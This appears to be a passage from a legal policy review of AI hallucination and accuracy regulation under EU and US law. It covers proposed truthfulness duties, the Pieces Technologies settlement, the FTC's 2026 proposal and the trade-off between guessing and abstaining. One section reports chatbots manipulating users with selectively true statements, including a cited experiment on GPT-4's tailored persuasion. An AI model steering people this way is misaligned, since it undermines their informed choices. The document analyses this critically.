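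### A proposed duty of truthfulness

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that EU law does not fully cover what they call careless speech, meaning plausible, confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. A single subtle error may do little damage, but many could gradually degrade science, education and the shared knowledge that democracies depend on. Laws that require one serious injury or an intention to deceive miss this kind of harm.

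The paper looks for a duty to tell the truth in human rights law, the AI Act, product liability rules and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It finds only limited duties for particular sectors. It then draws on the obligations towards truth that professionals such as scientists, teachers and librarians already have, and on a German case about Google's autocomplete, which had linked a businessman's name with fraud. From these it develops a duty for model providers to reduce careless speech and align their models with truth through open, democratic processes.

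The legal survey is persuasive, and the savings-limit example supports it. The evidence for long-term damage is weaker, because a gradual decline in shared knowledge is hard to measure and harder to attribute to chatbots. The German case supports only part of the proposal. The court held that Google had to act once it knew a suggestion violated someone's rights, which is narrower than a duty to make all output truthful in advance.

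Critics may fear that such a duty would make governments or companies the judges of truth. Wachter and her co-authors partly answer this concern by calling for the public to help decide what counts as truth. A duty about process could answer it more fully by requiring providers to test for errors, disclose the results and train models to decline to answer when their confidence is low. This would not require an official answer to every question, although someone would still have to decide which errors to test for.

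### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2025, worry about the opposite danger. They argue that regulators and companies already treat accuracy as the main cure for hallucination, and that relying on it too heavily can cause new harm. They call this the accuracy paradox. They still consider making models more accurate necessary, but not sufficient.

Li and colleagues' first argument is that as a model improves, people assume each answer is reliable and check less, so the remaining errors are more likely to get through. They cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey fits the argument, but it relies on self-reports and did not test whether greater accuracy led to more harm.

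Arithmetic also limits the claim. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, so that 1,000 answers contain 10 errors instead of 100. Even if users then stopped checking altogether, only 10 errors would get through. That would be more than before only if users had previously caught more than 90 of the 100. Total harm could still rise if people used the tool far more often or for more serious decisions.

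The second argument is that a chatbot can manipulate users with true statements. It can recommend a product with a correct price and a working link, and still steer the user by omitting cheaper alternatives. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that the paper cites, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of cases when it tailored its arguments to the individual. An accuracy test would not detect this influence. The AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

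Finally, Li and colleagues fear that if the law rewards agreement with an accepted answer, developers may train models to repeat mainstream views, reducing pluralism. The paper cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 293 writers, in which stories written with AI help were more fluent but also more alike. That experiment measured the effect of AI assistance, not of accuracy rules. Most of the paper's other evidence also supports concern about language models without showing that the pursuit of accuracy causes the problems.

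The paper's legal argument is also less secure than its title suggests. The paper argues that the AI Act treats accuracy as a sufficient safeguard, but high-risk systems must also meet requirements on transparency, data quality and human oversight. It also says that Article 15 applies too narrowly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law relies too much on accuracy. Data protection guidance also treats accuracy as more than a benchmark score. By the paper's own account, Sweden's regulator counts confidence thresholds and human review as accuracy measures.

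Some of the remedies would also serve the aims of Wachter and her co-authors. Li and colleagues want models to express uncertainty and abstain when appropriate, and want auditors to examine the company, the model and each application separately. They also want models to present several perspectives on contested subjects, which could conflict with a duty of truthfulness if that duty covered matters of opinion. Requiring a chatbot to state the savings limit for housing benefit does not threaten pluralism, because the limit has one correct value. But whether the limit is fair is a political question, and the answer should not be judged by an accuracy score.

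## Hallucination under US consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, has no accuracy standard for AI. A company can still break the law by misdescribing how accurate its product is.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, describes the FTC's 1983 test for deception in a comment to the agency. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decision about the product.

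The deception test applies mainly to what a company says about errors, not to the errors themselves. If a chatbot invents a court case, its maker has not necessarily deceived anyone, but it probably has if it advertised that the chatbot never invents cases. Large providers are usually careful about such claims. ICLE quotes OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and Anthropic's warning that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate. But a warning in fine print does not cure a misleading headline claim.

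A company also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim it makes. Advertising an error rate without evidence can therefore be unlawful, even if nobody knows the true rate. Vague praise is safer because the FTC treats obvious exaggeration as puffery that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, classifies slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery in his *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). A company that publishes no hallucination rate runs less legal risk than one that does, whereas the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy metrics.

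### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

States enforce their own deception laws alongside Section 5. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patient records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which equals 1 per 100,000.

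The Texas Attorney General said that an investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the settlement. Because the two sides settled, no court ruled on the dispute.

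Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but the settlement with Pieces focuses on future conduct. The company must either explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. According to State AG Report, it must also disclose how it calculates the metrics and any known risk of error. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if asked.

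Hospitals need those definitions because a rate of one in 100,000 could refer to summaries or to sentences. If each summary has 20 sentences, one severe error per 100,000 sentences means one per 5,000 summaries. Hospitals also need to know whether an omission can count as a severe error, and whether the company counts errors before or after staff correct them.

Proving such a low rate requires checking many summaries. Suppose a severe error occurs in a share *p* of summaries, independently each time, and the company checks *n* of them. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a company that finds no severe errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it must check about 300,000 summaries, compared with 598 for the hospital's limit of one in 200. If the company finds one severe error, it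 needs a sample of about 474,000.

At five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Even a company whose claim was true could fail, because if the real rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, a sample of 300,000 would contain at least one severe error 78% of the time.

Pieces had enough summaries to sample. It had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised limit, about 54 of them would contain a severe error. Software could help check the summaries, but if it missed half of the severe errors, the company would need to sample twice as many. The company would also need a larger sample if Pieces' tool copied one mistake into each day's summary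 of the same patient, because those errors would not be independent.

The FTC has brought cases over cruder claims. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, but the FTC said the tool was only about 53% accurate on general content in testing. The agency issued its order against DoNotPay in January 2025 and its order against Workado in August 2025. Sayyed cites both cases as sound uses of Section 5.

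A regulator could expose a claim like Workado's by testing a hundred texts, but a false claim of one error in 100,000 is much harder to catch. If Pieces' true rate had been ten times the advertised one, a regulator who checked 1,000 summaries would have had only about a 10% chance of finding even one severe error. This is why it matters that a company must have evidence before it advertises.

### Harm without a false claim

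Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which could in principle apply to a wrong answer even if the company never promised accuracy. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In a June 2023 report on chatbots, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks and lenders, warned that chatbots' wrong answers about financial products could harm customers and that banks relying on such chatbots could break consumer finance law. For example, if a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a payment due on the 10th is due on the 15th, the customer could be charged a late fee without having relied on any advertisement.

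The Bureau's report was a warning and did not set binding rules. A bank's legal duties come from the underlying statutes, so they do not depend on whether the Bureau still endorses the report.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubts that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a chatbot's false answer as an unfair injury. ICLE argues that a claim based on inaccuracy alone would probably fail because the First Amendment protects many false statements. This argument is a serious obstacle to claims about general conversation. It is weaker if a bank's chatbot gives a customer a false answer that leads to a late fee, because the fee is an ordinary financial loss and the answer was about the bank's own product.

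### The FTC's 2026 proposal

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement, which it released on 1 July 2026. The Federal Register published it on 7 July as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August.

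The FTC quotes AI companies' marketing, including Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It infers from such marketing that AI companies have promised to aim for the best output possible within technical and resource limits. It also cites a figure that over 90% of users do not check AI answers further. The FTC therefore considers a company likely to deceive users if it secretly steers its model towards some other aim. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the FTC's example of a developer that trains a model to override facts in order to correct "historical injustices".

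Ordinary hallucinations fall outside this theory. The FTC says in a footnote that they do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5" because they come from technological and resource limitations, not from a decision to pursue aims that users would not expect. But the ordinary deception test still applies to a company that misstates how often its model hallucinates, because that is a claim about its product. The footnote would not have protected Pieces if its advertised hallucination rate was false.

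Companies can also pursue aims other than accuracy if they disclose them. A notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The notice must be more prominent and persistent the further a model departs from what users expect. The FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

### The conflict with Colorado

The FTC says Colorado's AI Act could push companies into hidden steering. The legislature rewrote the Act in May 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Developers must supply documentation, and organisations that use the systems must notify the people affected. When someone sues for unlawful discrimination, the Act allocates fault between the developers and those organisations.

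The FTC fears that developers will distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for uneven results between groups, and then hide the loss of accuracy. It argues that a state law requiring companies to deceive customers would conflict with Section 5, and that federal law would preempt, or override, the state law to the extent of that conflict.

A developer that adjusts a loan-screening tool to reject fewer applicants from one group may mislead lenders if it still advertises the tool as built only to predict who will repay. But, as Sayyed argues, the developer could comply with both laws by telling lenders about the adjustment. The FTC would find this argument hard to answer because it says in its own proposal that disclosure can prevent deception.

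The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including Colorado's, add that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three US advocacy groups, cite a precedent from the Federal Communications Commission, which issued a policy statement on internet freedoms in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast. An appeals court threw out the resulting order in 2010, holding that policy statements do not delegate regulatory power. The FTC's statement would also be non-binding. When the agency proposed it, no federal court had ruled on whether Section 5 preempts a law like Colorado's.

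### Whether accuracy has one meaning

The three groups also argue that the FTC is asking for accuracy that language models cannot have. They see no clear way to call a model's behaviour as a whole accurate, even though single facts in its output can be right or wrong. They compare the model to a search engine's algorithm, which no one can call "accurate" either. Accuracy is easy to define for a medical classifier, because someone can compare its diagnoses with known answers.

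In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen illustrates the problem by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT also chose Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong. ZwillGen adds that there is no neutral model for developers to distort, because training is what makes a model accurate.

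This is a good objection to the FTC's idea of a single "best output", but it does not show that accuracy is meaningless for questions with one right answer. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience measure accuracy on those questions. Sayyed sensibly proposes that the FTC apply its theory only to verifiable claims, such as whether a system consulted the sources it said it would. The theory would then not cover advice about a marriage or a judgement on a disputed historical question.

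Sayyed also finds the evidence about consumers thin. If over 90% of people accept a chatbot's answers without checking them, they rely on it, but they may still expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that AI systems are likely to pursue several objectives at once. Sayyed wants surveys or similar evidence of what consumers think each company promised.

### Free speech

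Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, agree with the FTC that Colorado's law threatens free speech, but argue that the FTC's remedy could be worse. The earlier deception cases the FTC cites involved specific, measurable claims, such as an unsupported promise that a product prevented disease, whereas "truth-seeking" is an aspiration. Inserra and colleagues compare it with The New York Times' motto, "all the news that's fit to print", and Fox News's former slogan, "Fair & Balanced". Many people dispute both slogans, but few would want a federal agency to rule on them.

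ICLE reaches a similar conclusion through case law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to include in its main feed as protected expression. ICLE argues that choosing training data and setting policies for a chatbot's answers involve the same kind of editorial judgement. As Sayyed notes, the Court did not decide this point, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question in her separate opinion.

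The constitutional risk increases if the FTC enforces the statement selectively. Sayyed observes that the statement's examples of steering all concern left-wing aims, and that it exempts safety refusals without addressing whether they also depart from what users asked for. A future commission with different politics could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate or gender.

These objections are much weaker against cases like Pieces and Workado, because an advertised error rate is a factual claim about a product, and a regulator can test it without judging anyone's opinions. ICLE accepts that the FTC may pursue false or misleading factual claims in advertising, and the three advocacy groups call the FTC's earlier AI cases meaningful consumer protection.

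### Guessing as a design choice

The proposal's exemption for hallucinations depends on distinguishing technical limits from design decisions. But developers partly control how often their models guess, because they can train them to abstain, though most benchmarks have rewarded guessing. ZwillGen points out that deciding when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty is a form of steering.

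Suppose a model is asked 1,000 factual questions. It has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each of 700 of them and a 30% chance on each of the other 300. The developer can let it answer every question or train it to abstain on those 300.

| | Answers everything | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 755 | 665 |
| False answers | 245 | 35 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 66.5% |
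| Hallucination rate | 100% | 10% |

The model's knowledge is the same in both columns, so only 35 of the 245 false answers are unavoidable in this example. The other 210 depend on whether the developer has the model guess or abstain when uncertain. Abstaining also lowers accuracy by nine percentage points, because some of the guesses would have been right. If the FTC measured accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly, a developer could therefore be accused of suppressing accuracy by making its model acknowledge uncertainty more often.

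Real models' confidence estimates are less reliable than this, so some errors that look avoidable would remain at any setting. The choice of setting still has large effects, as the drop in guessing between two OpenAI models in Artificial Analysis' tests suggests. To some extent, then, hallucinations are already avoidable results of design choices. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other signatories object to the FTC's footnote because hallucinations may eventually become avoidable in this way.

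Under the FTC's theory, a design choice breaks the law only if it serves an aim that users would not reasonably expect. A developer that lets its model guess because users dislike refusals is arguably giving them what they want, but a developer that does it to climb a benchmark ranking is serving its own marketing. Since the two models could give identical answers, the FTC would probably need internal documents to establish each developer's aim. Inserra and colleagues raise the same difficulty about political bias, asking how the FTC would distinguish a hallucination from an agenda and whether a company could escape liability by calling a distortion a mistake.

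Sayyed would keep the footnote and extend it to ordinary trade-offs between objectives, which would probably protect a developer's choice about whether its model guesses when unsure. That protection would be reasonable for companies that make no promises about guessing. It should not cover a company that advertises a chatbot as admitting when it is unsure and then trains it to guess, because that would already count as deceptive under the 1983 test.
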